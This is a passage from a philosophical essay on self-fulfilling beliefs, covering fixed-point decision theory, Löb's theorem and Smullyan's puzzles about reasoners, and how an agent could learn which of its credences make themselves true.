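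Changing the score doesn't avoid this preference for extremes. Suppose a very cautious score gave a penalty of 1 for a credence of 0.5, whatever the truth, and a penalty for a credence of 0.99 of 0 if it turned out right and 1,000 if it turned out wrong. At a fixed point of 0.99, the expected penalty would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a fixed point of 0.5 would be better. But 0.5 would then also be better for someone who knew that the chance was 0.99 whatever she believed, even though she ought to have a credence of 0.99. Reaber concludes that any score cautious enough to make the middle fixed point better in this way conflicts with the Principal Principle.

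He finds it implausible that rationality should require extreme fixed points, and a further example supports him. Suppose that a pill's dependence function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, with expected scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16, where lower is more accurate. To be as accurate as possible, the patient should settle on 0.1. But her credence would match her chance of recovery just as well at 0.8, so she would be lowering that chance from 0.8 to 0.1 only to make the outcome slightly easier to predict.

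### Antill's optimistic reasons

None of these standards gives any weight to the patient's wish to get better. Velleman does, but only as a preference that breaks a tie, and Antill argues that a preference can't break one. He distinguishes between acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. These normally go together, but the patient knows that any answer she gives about the pill will be true, and she doesn't yet know whether the pill will cure her.

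According to Antill, practical choices are different. A person may have sufficient reason to choose either lemonade or iced tea, since both can quench a thirst. But a cure and no cure can't both happen, so a sufficient reason to believe in one has to count against the other. Even if both beliefs were permissible, her preference would be the wrong sort of thing to decide between them, because it doesn't seem to bear on what will happen. A volunteer whose moral reasons are balanced between the Red Cross and a soup kitchen, by contrast, can choose the Red Cross because he would rather learn first aid than cook, since his preference bears on what to do.

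Antill nevertheless thinks she should expect the cure. He distinguishes two kinds of reason that the phrase "believe what you need" conflates. A pragmatic reason, such as the one Pascal's wager supplies, shows something good about having a belief, while an optimistic reason shows something good about what is believed. Williams described a father who wants to believe that his son, lost at sea, is alive. A hypnotist could give him the belief, but he wants his son to be alive. The father's love supplies an optimistic reason.

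For most self-fulfilling beliefs, pragmatic and optimistic reasons support the same belief, because a belief that produces something good is a good belief to have. They conflict in Antill's example, where believing that you will get hiccups gives you hiccups, and a millionaire offers you a million dollars to believe it. The money is a pragmatic reason for the belief, and the discomfort of hiccups is an optimistic reason against it. On Antill's view, only the optimistic reason can justify what you believe.

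This looks like a licence for wishful thinking, so Antill has to show how the goodness of a cure could be a reason to think that it will happen. People settle questions of fact in many ways, such as generalizing from instances, inferring the best explanation of some footprints, or predicting rain from clouds. Antill argues that deciding is another. Someone who wonders whether she will walk home can weigh the reasons for walking, decide to walk, and thereby conclude that she will. This is a reliable way to reach the truth if the matter is under her control, and decisions are properly based on what would be good. So the merits of walking can be her reasons for believing that she will walk. She doesn't have to treat her decision as evidence and infer the walk from it, just as someone who infers the best explanation doesn't have to reason about the reliability of that method.

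When the patient learns how the strict pill works, she sees that her cure depends on what she concludes. Antill says she can then stop asking how likely the cure is and ask whether to have it. She decides to be cured, for the obvious reasons, and her conclusion that she will recover is true and well founded.

Antill's account is weakest on control. Walking home is an action, but recovering from a headache and becoming a millionaire are not. Antill admits that an effect can depend on something in a person without being under her control, as it would if it depended on whether she hiccupped. He has no decisive argument that self-fulfilling beliefs are different, and suggests that the relevant kind of control has more to do with wishing than with willing. The King's Advisor case illustrates the problem. The practised advisor, whose credences follow his preferences, fits Antill's description well,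 but the anxious one can decide that a prisoner should live and still expect him to die, so deciding isn't a reliable way for him to find out what will happen.

Antill's account is also limited to beliefs that are enough to make themselves true. It does not cover a pill with fixed points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, where no attitude guarantees an outcome. That case requires a rule about credences.

### Fixed-point decision theory

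In *When wishful thinking works*, AlexMennen (2018) set out a rule of this kind and credited the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*. Abram Demski has since developed the idea under the name Garrabrant gave it, fixed-point decision theory (FixDT).

The rule requires a broader dependence function. Let *p* be a complete set of consistent credences, with a probability *p*(*w*) for every possible world *w*. Let *f*(*p*) be the set of probabilities that would be correct if the person had the credences *p*. FixDT then imposes two constraints:

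1. The epistemic constraint is that *p* must be a fixed point, so *f*(*p*) = *p*.
2. The instrumental constraint is that, among the fixed points, *p* must have the highest expected utility.

If *U*(*w*) is the utility of the world *w*, the rule is to choose

*p*\* = argmax Σ *p*(*w*)*U*(*w*), over all *p* with *f*(*p*) = *p*,

where "argmax" means the *p* that makes the sum largest.

The own-lights rule maximizes this same sum. That rule fails because a person who follows it scores a belief using probabilities that the belief itself has distorted. At a fixed point, the believer's probabilities are correct, so the belief cannot have distorted them. Someone who evaluated the fixed points from outside, by what would really happen if the believer held each one, would get the same numbers.

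With the strict pill, and 10 units for a recovery, the fixed points are worth 0 and 10, so the patient should expect to recover. With the pill that has three fixed points, they are worth 1, 4 and 8, so her credence should be 0.8. If she has taken poison, *f* is flat at 0, so she has to expect not to recover. The farmer can't earn his million by believing that pigs fly, because his credence doesn't affect whether they do. Emily also has to believe that there is a child on the grass.

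FixDT also resolves the worry about contradictory beliefs raised in *On decision-prediction fixed points*. Under FixDT, a person chooses a single set of probabilities for everything rather than choosing her beliefs one at a time, and any such set is consistent.

FixDT doesn't separate optimistic from pragmatic reasons. In the hiccups case, suppose the hiccups have a value of -5 and the million dollars a value of 100. At one fixed point, the person is certain she will get both the hiccups and the money, for a total value of 95. At the other, she expects neither, for a value of 0. FixDT selects the first. Antill's rule is to believe what would be best if true, so it rejects the belief in hiccups because they are unpleasant. If the person is right about the offer, following FixDT leaves her 95 units better off and no less accurate, so it is hard to see what she gains by ignoring the bribe.

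AlexMennen also applies the rule to actions. Suppose a person does whatever she believes she will do. Every set of probabilities over her actions is then a fixed point, much as every credence is in the King's Advisor. If the train is worth 8 to her and the bus 5, and her credence that she will take the train is *q*, her expected utility is 8*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 3*q*. This is highest when she is certain of taking the train, so she takes it. She would also take the train under ordinary decision theory. In Demski's version, an agent needs no separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs. For example, a robot's motor could be wired to turn on when the robot is confident enough that it will. This is close to Velleman's view that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs, except that the rule itself includes the preference he used to break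 ties.

The same idea explains why someone might deliberately choose at random. Suppose that two people each show heads or tails, and that you win 1 unit if the coins differ and lose 1 if they match. Your opponent knows your credence *q* that you will show heads. If *q* is above 1/2, she shows heads, and you expect (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*, which is negative. If *q* is below 1/2, she shows tails, and you again expect to lose. At exactly 1/2 you expect 0, the best you can do. If your opponent's move didn't depend on your beliefs, you would have no reason to randomize.

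### Why only fixed points?

FixDT can rule out beliefs that would lead to better outcomes. It limits James's climber to his fixed point, a credence of two thirds that he will succeed, although certainty of success would cut his risk of death from one in three to one in ten. Why should he accept this restriction?

AlexMennen replies that a person can't choose a credence off the fixed points for the sake of its consequences. With the weaker sugar pill, a patient might consider being certain of recovery because her chance would then be *f*(1) = 0.8. But if that is her reason, she is relying on the figure of 0.8, so her real credence is 0.8. Her chance depends on that credence, so it is *f*(0.8) = 0.68. As she takes each new figure into account, her chance falls to 0.608, then to about 0.565, and eventually to the fixed point of 0.5, and she loses the benefit that attracted her.

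This is convincing for someone who chooses a belief and holds it in the same clear state of mind, but less convincing for someone who can choose it in one state and hold it in another. If a hypnotist makes the patient certain of recovery and has her forget why, her certainty really will give her a 0.8 chance of recovering with the pill. The climber might likewise shout encouragement at himself until he stopped calculating. So the reply shows that reflective people can't benefit from a credence they know to be wrong, but not that such a credence would be useless to them if they could get it.

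### A test on heaven

To see how FixDT deals with extravagant promises, suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that anyone whose credence in going to heaven is above some threshold will go there, and a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that there is no heaven. Her dependence function is 0.01 above the threshold and 0 at or below it.

If the threshold is 0.5, a credence of 0.9 in going to heaven would give her a chance of only 0.01, so it isn't a fixed point. A credence of 0.01 isn't one either, because it is below the threshold and so gives her no chance. Only 0 is a fixed point, so FixDT requires her to be certain that she isn't going to heaven, however good heaven would be.

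If the threshold is 0.005, a credence of 0 is still fixed, but a credence of 0.01 now qualifies her for the reward if the hypothesis is true, so her chance of getting it is 0.01, as she believes. Suppose heaven is worth *N* units and living with this small hope makes her life worse by 1 unit. The higher fixed point is then worth 0.01*N* − 1, so FixDT selects it whenever *N* is more than 100. In general, a reward of this kind adds a second fixed point only if the threshold is lower than the weight she gives to the hypothesis.

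| Weight on the hypothesis | Threshold | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 and 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.6 |
| One in a million | One in ten million | 0 and one in a million |

However large the prize, her credence now never rises above the weight she already gave the hypothesis, whereas under the own-lights rule it goes to 1, and in Caplin and Leahy's model it can come arbitrarily close to 1. A doubter will therefore not form the firm belief that a god demands of her. Someone who judges beliefs by their consequences may count this as a fault of FixDT, since the woman forgoes certainty even though she estimates that it would be worth 0.01*N* to her.

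The size of the prize can still determine which fixed point she chooses. In the last row of the table, a large enough *N* makes a one-in-a-million hope worth any finite sacrifice. The problem of many gods also returns if there are rival heavens. Suppose one god has a weight of 0.01 and offers 1,000 units, another has a weight of 0.001 and offers a million, and each rewards only people with a high enough credence in his own heaven and none in the other's. The fixed points are worth 10 and 1,000, so she should choose the one for the less likely god. If the prizes have no limit, there may be no best fixed point.

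FixDT also takes the weights of 0.01 and 0.99 as given. If she could choose them for their usefulness too, she would put all her weight on the generous hypothesis, and certainty of heaven would become a fixed point. Like the present-opinion rule, FixDT depends on some opinions that she didn't adopt for their payoff, in this case opinions about how her beliefs affect the world.

Even the demanding god can get around the epistemic constraint if he waits. Suppose he will check next year whether her credence is above 0.5, and that for 1 unit she can take a course of services and sermons that is sure to make her a believer by then. Today she can have a credence of 1 that she will take the course and 0.01 that she will go to heaven, and both are correct. This fixed point is worth 0.01*N* − 1, so under FixDT she should enrol if the prize is large, as Pascal advised. Next year she will be far more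 confident than her present opinions warrant. She could rule this out by requiring her future credences to be fixed points too. She would then have to refuse the course, but she could still see a hypnotist before taking the strict sugar pill, because the certainty he gave her would be correct.

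## What a reasoner who follows proofs is forced to believe

Fixed-point decision theory assumes that a patient can look over several beliefs, see that each would be correct if she held it, and pick one. Some reasoners can't do this. Suppose a reasoner has no degrees of belief and believes exactly the sentences that its axioms and rules prove. If it can prove that believing in a cure would bring the cure about, it has to believe in the cure, whether or not the cure would be useful to it.

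A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a code number. A claim about what the system can prove then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system may be able to prove.

Gödel used this method to construct a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that a system like Peano arithmetic can't prove such a sentence, although someone reasoning from outside the system can see that it is true.

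### Löb's theorem

In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Löb proved that if a system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" seems safe to assume. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will grant that if it proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that if-then statement unless it proves the conjecture itself.

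Write □A for "A is provable" and A → B for "if A, then B". The proof of the theorem uses three properties of provability:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- Distribution: the system proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- Introspection: the system proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Gödel's method supplies such a sentence for any P, and the system proves the equivalence. Now assume that the system proves □P → P. In the version that Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, give, the argument inside the system runs roughly as follows:

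1. Suppose □L.
2. Then □□L, by introspection.
3. Also □(□L → P), because L is provably equivalent to □L → P. This uses necessitation and distribution.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □P, by distribution.
5. □P gives P, by the assumption about P.
6. So □L → P, which no longer depends on supposing □L.
7. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
8. It therefore proves □L, by necessitation.
9. Lines 6 and 8 give P.

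The proof uses the assumption about P only at line 5. Without it, the system can show that if L is provable then P is provable too, but it can't go from "P is provable" to P.

Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language that has the same structure. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A must be true. That is the content of B, so B is true, and therefore A is true. By this argument every sentence would be true. Löb's theorem avoids this conclusion because it is about provability. We can always infer A from "A is true", but inferring A from "A is provable" takes an extra premise, which the system has only for some sentences.

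### Henkin's question

Löb was answering a question that the American logician Leon Henkin had published in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether the system can prove a sentence that expresses its own provability. Either answer seems possible at first, because the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it isn't. A person considering "I believe this sentence" is in a similar position, since she will be right whether she accepts it or rejects it.

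A reasoner who follows proofs has no choice about whether to believe Henkin's sentence, K. Since K is equivalent to □K, the system proves □K → K, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves K. So K is provable and true. A consistent system also can't refute K. Halbach and Visser point out that refuting K would amount to proving that K is unprovable. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that K is unprovable would also prove that the system is consistent. Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

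The logician Georg Kreisel had given a different answer in 1953: it depends on how one expresses provability. If we replace "is provable" with "is this very sentence, or is provable", the new version of Henkin's sentence is trivially provable. If we use "is not this very sentence, and is provable" instead, the system refutes it. In a consistent system both phrases apply to exactly the provable sentences, but Henkin objected that they don't mean "provable". Löb's three properties give a more definite reason to set the second phrase aside, which is that it violates distribution.

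Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The paper's referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later told Visser that he had been the referee.

In the 1970s, logicians found that Henkin's question is typical in having a single answer. If a sentence appears in its own defining condition only inside "is provable", then all the sentences that meet the condition are provably equivalent, and one of them contains no self-reference. K is equivalent to 0 = 0, Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the system's consistency, and L is equivalent to □P → P. So a reasoner who follows proofs doesn't have to choose among solutions. A dependence function, by contrast, can have three fixed points or none.

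### The cure on the island

In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan turned these results into stories about belief. His "reasoner of type 4" accepts the basic laws of logic, draws conclusions from what she believes, and knows that she does. Whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it, and she knows this too. Her beliefs, including everything she will ever come to believe, therefore have Löb's three properties.

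In one story, a reasoner of type 4 has rheumatism and hears that the sulfur baths on an island might help. Her doctor tells her that the cure is largely psychological and will work if she believes it will. She trusts him and takes the cure, but the next day she starts to worry. She has no evidence that the cure will work or that she will ever believe it will.

Every native of the island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. In the simpler of Smullyan's versions, a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." She reasons as follows. Suppose she comes to believe that he is a knight. She will then believe what he said, and she will also know that she believes he is a knight, so she will conclude that the cure will work. According to the doctor, it will then work. So if she ever believes that the native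 is a knight, the cure will work. This is what he told her, so he is a knight. Now that she believes he is a knight, she concludes that the cure will work.

If the doctor was right, she will recover. She hasn't chosen to believe in the cure, and the argument doesn't use her wish to get better. The statement that the native is a knight corresponds to L, and the doctor's promise is the premise that if she believes in the cure, it will work.

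The native doesn't have to know anything about medicine. In another version he tells her that the cure will not work and that she will believe he is a knave. She still comes to believe in the cure, because "he is a knave" takes the place of L. A reasoner who can construct such sentences herself, as is possible in Peano arithmetic, doesn't need a native. She believes in the cure as soon as she accepts the doctor's promise.

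Smullyan also has a version about salvation. A theology student asks his professor whether God exists and whether he will be saved. The professor makes four claims, and the student believes them all:

1. If you believe that you will be saved, you will be saved.
2. If God exists and you believe that God exists, you will be saved.
3. If God doesn't exist, you will believe that God exists.
4. You will be saved only if God exists.

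Claims 2 to 4 make "God exists" equivalent to "if I believe that God exists, I will be saved". Claim 2 gives one direction. For the other, suppose that the student will be saved if he believes in God. If he does believe, he will be saved, so God exists by claim 4. If he doesn't believe, God exists by claim 3. "God exists" therefore corresponds to L, and claim 1 to the doctor's promise. The student concludes that he will be saved and, by claim 4, that God exists. If the professor's claims are true, he is right about both, but he has only the professor's word that they are true.

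The heaven sentence, "if I believe this sentence, I go to heaven", also has the form of L, but it comes without a promise like the doctor's. A reasoner of type 4 can show that if she believes the sentence, she will believe that she is going to heaven. To conclude that she is going to heaven, she would also have to accept that believing she is going to heaven would take her there.

### Bad outcomes as well as good ones

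Löb's proof works whether or not P is desirable. If the doctor had told the patient that the baths would cripple her as long as she believed they would, she would have had to believe that they would cripple her. Following proofs therefore can't serve as a rule for selecting beliefs, even when it happens to produce a useful one.

The result has little to do with what would be good for the patient, as two pills show. One is the strict sugar pill, and the other is a less strict pill that works for everyone except people who expect it to fail. Suppose a reasoner of type 4 who can construct sentences like L knows the exact rule for her pill.

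| Pill | She expects a cure | She expects neither | She expects failure | What she has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Works | Fails | Fails | It will work |
| Generous | Works | Works | Fails | It will fail |

With the strict pill, "it will work" is equivalent to "I believe that it will work". That makes "it will work" a Henkin sentence, so she believes it and recovers. With the generous pill, "it will fail" is equivalent to "I believe that it will fail", so by the same reasoning she believes it will fail and stays ill. She does worse with the generous pill even though it helps more people. Someone using FixDT could expect a cure from either pill and get it.

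Smullyan has a puzzle with the same structure as the generous pill. A native tells a reasoner of type 4 that she will never believe he is a knave. If she can construct sentences like L, she has to believe that he is a knave, which makes his statement false and her belief true.

Something similar can happen between computer programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) mentions research showing that agents whose beliefs obey Löb's theorem can cooperate in this game. Suppose that two programs can read each other's code and have unlimited time to search for proofs, and that each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's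 theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

Now suppose that each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Both programs then defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier. If it were provable that both defect, both would find the proof and defect, and by the same theorem this implies that they do defect.

Smullyan's own example of a bad self-fulfilling belief is a type 4 reasoner's fear that believing in her own consistency would make her inconsistent. If she has this fear, it is justified. Suppose she comes to believe that she is consistent. She notices that she believes it, infers from her fear that she is inconsistent, and now has contradictory beliefs. She can work this out in advance, so she knows that if she had the fear, it would be justified. By Löb's theorem, she must then have the fear, provided she can construct sentences like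 L.

### Why two options can't both stay open

An ordinary patient can describe a self-fulfilling pill with two conditionals: "if I believe it will work, it will work" and "if I believe it will fail, it will fail". Someone who assigns credences can accept both and then decide which belief to have, but a reasoner of type 4 who can construct sentences like L can't. By Löb's theorem, accepting the first conditional leads her to believe that the pill will work, and accepting the second leads her to believe that it will fail. Since anything follows from a contradiction, she then believes every sentence.

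The description of the pill is consistent, since a nurse can accept both conditionals about the patient and wait to see which belief the patient forms. The trouble arises only when the patient accepts both about herself. If she accepts just one, she is forced into the belief it describes, and if she accepts neither, she doesn't know how her pill works.

With the strict pill, she can at least know the rule that it works if and only if she believes it will. But this doesn't commit her to the second conditional, "if I believe it will fail, it will fail". To derive that, she would have to assume that if she believes the pill will fail, she doesn't also believe it will work. She has already proved that it will work, so this amounts to assuming her own consistency, which she can't prove unless she is inconsistent.

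Choosing what to do raises the same difficulty if Velleman is right that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose a reasoner of type 4 accepts that if she believes she will have tea, she will, and accepts the same of coffee. She must then believe she will have both. If she also knows that she will have only one drink, her beliefs are inconsistent.

The patient with credences avoids this because she can tell which belief she doesn't have. If she is certain that the pill will fail, she knows that she doesn't expect it to work, so the conditional about expecting it to work gives her no reason to change her mind. Smullyan shows that a consistent reasoner of type 4 who can construct sentences like L can never know of any sentence that she doesn't believe it. An inconsistent reasoner believes everything, so if she knew of even one sentence that she didn't believe, she could prove that she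 is consistent, which she can't do. Such a reasoner therefore can't rule out an option by noting that she hasn't adopted it.

L can also cause a problem for an agent with credences. If she knows her own credences exactly, she can't have a consistent credence in the sentence "if my credence in this sentence is 1, then P" unless she is certain of P. The slight uncertainty about her own credences that Christiano and his colleagues allow solves this. She can be certain of the sentence while thinking that her credence in it falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, so the sentence gives her no reason to believe P.

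### Whether people are reasoners of this kind

Smullyan admits that his reasoners are highly idealized. They believe infinitely many logical truths, which he says would take something like immortality. But this idealization matters less than it seems, because a person can follow the nine lines of Löb's argument in a few minutes.

A more important requirement is that the patient be sure how she would reason from a belief she doesn't yet have. She needs to know that if she ever took the native for a knight, she would notice this belief, combine it with his remark, and conclude that the cure will work. Real people often fail to draw such conclusions. Once she admits that she might fail too, she can say only that she would probably come to believe in the cure, and the proof fails at that step.

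The doctor's promise is also stronger than any a real doctor could honestly make. With the weaker sugar pill, a patient who is certain of recovery has only a 0.8 chance of recovering. The statement "If I believe that I will recover, I will" is therefore false, and she cannot use it as a premise.

Ahrenbach defends one part of the application to people, arguing that most people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic of human belief has to include sentences like L. KD45, the logic that philosophers and computer scientists most often use for belief, assumes that people never believe contradictions and that they know what they believe and what they don't. Ahrenbach shows that if we add sentences like L, these assumptions imply that everyone believes a contradiction. He concludes that KD45 doesn't fit human-like believers and proposes weaker logics.

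This is a good argument against using KD45 for people who think about such sentences, but it gives less support to the idea that Löb's theorem governs what people believe. People can understand a self-referential sentence without trusting every argument that uses it. For example, people who understand "If this sentence is true, then so is A" don't accept the argument from it that every sentence is true. They conclude that something is wrong with the argument, often before they can say what.

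Smullyan's reasoners can't respond in this way, because they never give up a belief. He stipulates that a visitor goes on believing the rules of the island even when they lead her to a contradiction, though he expects that he and his readers would begin to doubt them. In a related puzzle, he advises a visitor to refuse to believe the rules at all. That isn't possible in Peano arithmetic, because the equivalence that defines L is one of its theorems. But a human patient who accepted both conditionals about her pill, and then saw one proof that it would work and another that it would fail, would doubt the proofs rather than start believing everything. She would still have to decide what to expect from the pill.

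## Learning which beliefs make themselves true

To choose the best fixed point, a patient has to know her pill's dependence function. In every example so far, somebody has told her what it is. If nobody does, she has to work it out from experience. After each dose she finds out whether her headache goes away, but not how likely that was. She also sees only what happens at the credence she has, not what would have happened at a different one.

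Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in a cure on each of a hundred days, and the pill works on 50 of them. She can conclude that *f*(0.5) is about 0.5. This fits the weaker sugar pill, with *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*, and a pill that works half the time whatever she believes. It also fits a pill with the urn's function, *f*(*c*) = 3*c*² − 2*c*³, which would have cured her every day if she had been certain it would. Another hundred days at 0.5 wouldn't help her tell these pills apart.

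Abram Demski's post *FixDT* treats this learning problem as the main obstacle to fixed-point decision theory. FixDT doesn't need a list of actions, but that gains little if a programmer still has to tell a robot which motors respond to which credences. Demski wants the robot to learn this itself.

He compares the dependence function to a calibration curve, which shows how often events happen for each probability a forecaster gives them. If it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts a 90% chance of rain, she should lower those forecasts to 80%. But if the event responds to her forecast, lowering it to 80% might change the frequency to 70%, or to 100%. If she could try many credences and read off the chance at each, she could learn the curve simply by fitting a line to the data.

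### A false hypothesis that nothing refutes

Demski imagines an agent with several hypotheses about the dependence function, each with a weight. The agent's overall function is the weighted average of these hypotheses, and the agent has to choose one of its fixed points. Demski makes this task as easy as possible by including the true function among the hypotheses.

Suppose the true function is the strict pill's, which gives a chance of 1 if her credence is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its good fixed point is 1 and its bad one is 0. Her only other hypothesis is *f*(*c*) = *c*/2, which puts the chance halfway between her credence and the bad fixed point. If she gives this false hypothesis weight *w*, her overall function is *wc*/2 for credences below 0.5 and *wc*/2 + (1 − *w*) for credences of 0.5 or more.

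A credence of 0 is always a fixed point of this function. Solving *c* = *wc*/2 + (1 − *w*) gives a second candidate, *c* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *w*/2), which is a fixed point only if it is at least 0.5, meaning *w* is at most two thirds.

| Weight of the false hypothesis | Her best fixed point | What happens if she holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The pill works |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | The pill works |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | The pill works |
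| 0.6 | 0.57 | The pill works |
| 0.7 | 0 | The pill fails |
| 0.9 | 0 | The pill fails |

Suppose she now updates by Bayes' rule. After each dose, she multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis and divides by her own prior credence in that outcome. If she starts with a weight of 0.5 on the false hypothesis, her credence in a cure is two thirds, and the probability of a cure under the false hypothesis is half that. The pill works, so the weight of the false hypothesis halves to 0.25. Her credence in a cure rises to 0.86, the pill works again, and the weight halves again. Within a few doses, she is nearly certain of both the true hypothesis and a cure.

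If she starts with a weight of 0.7 instead, her only fixed point is 0. She expects the pill to fail, and it does. Both hypotheses gave failure a probability of 1, so their weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The same thing happens every day after that, so her predictions are always correct but the pill never cures her.

Demski explains the general difficulty in terms of how hypotheses correct an agent's credences. Suppose her credence in some event is one half and a hypothesis gives it one third, pulling her credence down. If the event doesn't happen, the hypothesis gains weight. But when she is at a fixed point of the true function, the true hypothesis doesn't pull her credence in either direction, so it can't gain weight. She also can't penalize a hypothesis for wrongly ruling out a fixed point she isn't at.

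These are reasons for pessimism, but Demski says he hasn't shown that learning is impossible, and he invites readers to find a way to make it work. The example also depends on the starting weights, since the patient learns everything she needs if she begins with 0.6 on the false hypothesis.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. The urn's function, 3*c*² − 2*c*³, has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If a person's credence in A is 0.6, the chance of A is 0.648. If she then adopts 0.648 as her credence, the chance becomes 0.716, and repeating this gives 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, approaching 1. Starting from 0.4, she would approach 0 instead. So 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points and 0.5 is a repelling one.

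A fixed point attracts nearby credences if the function's slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is above 1 or below −1. At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a credence 0.01 above the fixed point produces a chance 0.015 above it, and following the chance takes her farther away. At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so errors shrink quickly. For instance, a credence of 0.95 produces a chance of 0.993.

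Demski argues that the agent can probably learn the attracting fixed points, because experience near them favours the right hypotheses. Suppose her credence in A is 0.6. One of her hypotheses gives A a probability of 0.65, which moves her credence towards 1, and another gives it 0.5, which moves her credence back towards 0.5. The real chance is 0.648, so the first hypothesis's weight changes on average by a factor of 0.648 × 0.65/0.6 + 0.352 × 0.35/0.4 = 1.01, and the second's by a factor of 0.98. As weight shifts to the first hypothesis, her credence moves away from 0.5.

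A steep downward slope is less of a problem than this test suggests. Alice's boss is unsure only when her credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the function from her credence to the chance has a slope of −50 at its fixed point. If she adopted each new chance as her credence, she would swing between extremes. But any credence above 0.5 is too high and any below it is too low, so she can get close to 0.5 by adjusting in small enough steps. When the slope is above 1, even small steps lead away from the fixed point.

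Even if an agent can learn every attracting fixed point, she may not learn the one she wants, because, as Demski warns, the attracting ones may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. An agent can also miss a fixed point that attracts, as the patient with the strict pill did. Attraction works only on beliefs that are already close enough to the fixed point, and the false hypothesis kept hers too far away.

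Smoother functions are even easier to block. Suppose the true function is the urn's, the person wants A to be true, and the false hypothesis again puts the chance at *c*/2, half her credence. The urn's chance is at most 1.125 times her credence, and reaches that ratio when her credence is 0.75. A fixed point above 0 therefore exists only if 0.5*w* + 1.125(1 − *w*) is at least 1. This requires *w* to be at most one fifth, compared with two thirds for the strict pill.

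With a smooth function, bad luck can also trap someone who started well. If *w* is 0.1, her best fixed point is about 0.936, which gives A a real chance of about 0.988. If A happens, the weight of the false hypothesis halves. But A has a 1.2% chance of not happening. The false hypothesis gave that outcome a much higher probability, so if it occurs, the hypothesis's weight jumps from 0.1 to about 0.84. Her only fixed point is then 0, where A never happens and she never gets evidence that she was right the first time.

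### Actuators biased toward success

Whether a fixed point attracts depends on how the world responds to the agent, and a designer can sometimes choose that response. Demski considers a robot whose motor reads the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. If the motor turns on with that probability, then *f*(*c*) = *c*. Every credence is then a fixed point, but none attracts or repels, so experience doesn't move the robot toward any of them.

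Demski's remedy comes from active inference, a theory of the brain in which some of our predictions control our movements, and goals are predictions biased toward success. A "friendly actuator" would take the robot's credence, shift it toward the better outcome, and act on the result. If it is better for the motor to run, the actuator's function might be *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.8*c*. Its only fixed point is 1, and a credence that began at 0.5 would rise toward it, to 0.6, 0.68, 0.744 and so on. The robot could no longer learn to keep the motor off, but Demski doesn't consider this much of a loss, since the robot wouldn't want to.

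The drawback is that the motor needs a way to determine which outcome is better. That may be easy for a single switch, but whether a robot should turn left can depend on everything it believes about the room. The motor would then have to use those beliefs to work out the best action. Demski observes that the motor might as well take that action directly, which would be ordinary decision theory again.

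One could bias the agent's own credences instead, as a news network might skew its forecasts of bank runs. Demski objects that the resulting numbers would no longer be calibrated, and it would be unclear why anyone should still call them probabilities.

*Agents as Webs of Beliefs*, a 2026 post that builds on Demski's, gives an example of what biased credences do. A runner thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence in winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. She then makes winning her goal by fixing her credence in winning at 0.28. To be consistent, she has to raise her credence in training to 0.75, and if that credence is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

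This helps her, but someone who wants to win should train with certainty. The 0.75 comes only from the credence in winning that she happened to fix. If she had fixed it at 0.5, no amount of training would have justified it, and she would have had to distort her other beliefs, such as how much training helps.

The post proposes a gentle upward pressure on her credence in winning instead of a fixed value. Her evidence holds the figures of 0.36 and 0.04 in place. Nothing holds her credence in training in place, because it will be correct whatever it is. Even a slight pressure can therefore raise it to nearly 1. This elegantly lets wishes affect only the beliefs they can make true. But the post admits that such an agent may get stuck, since it has no way to jump to a better fixed point. The patient who is certain that the strict pill will fail is stuck in this way, because raising her credence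 from 0 to 0.05 leaves her chance of a cure at 0. Her chance doesn't change until her credence reaches 0.5.

### Trying out another credence

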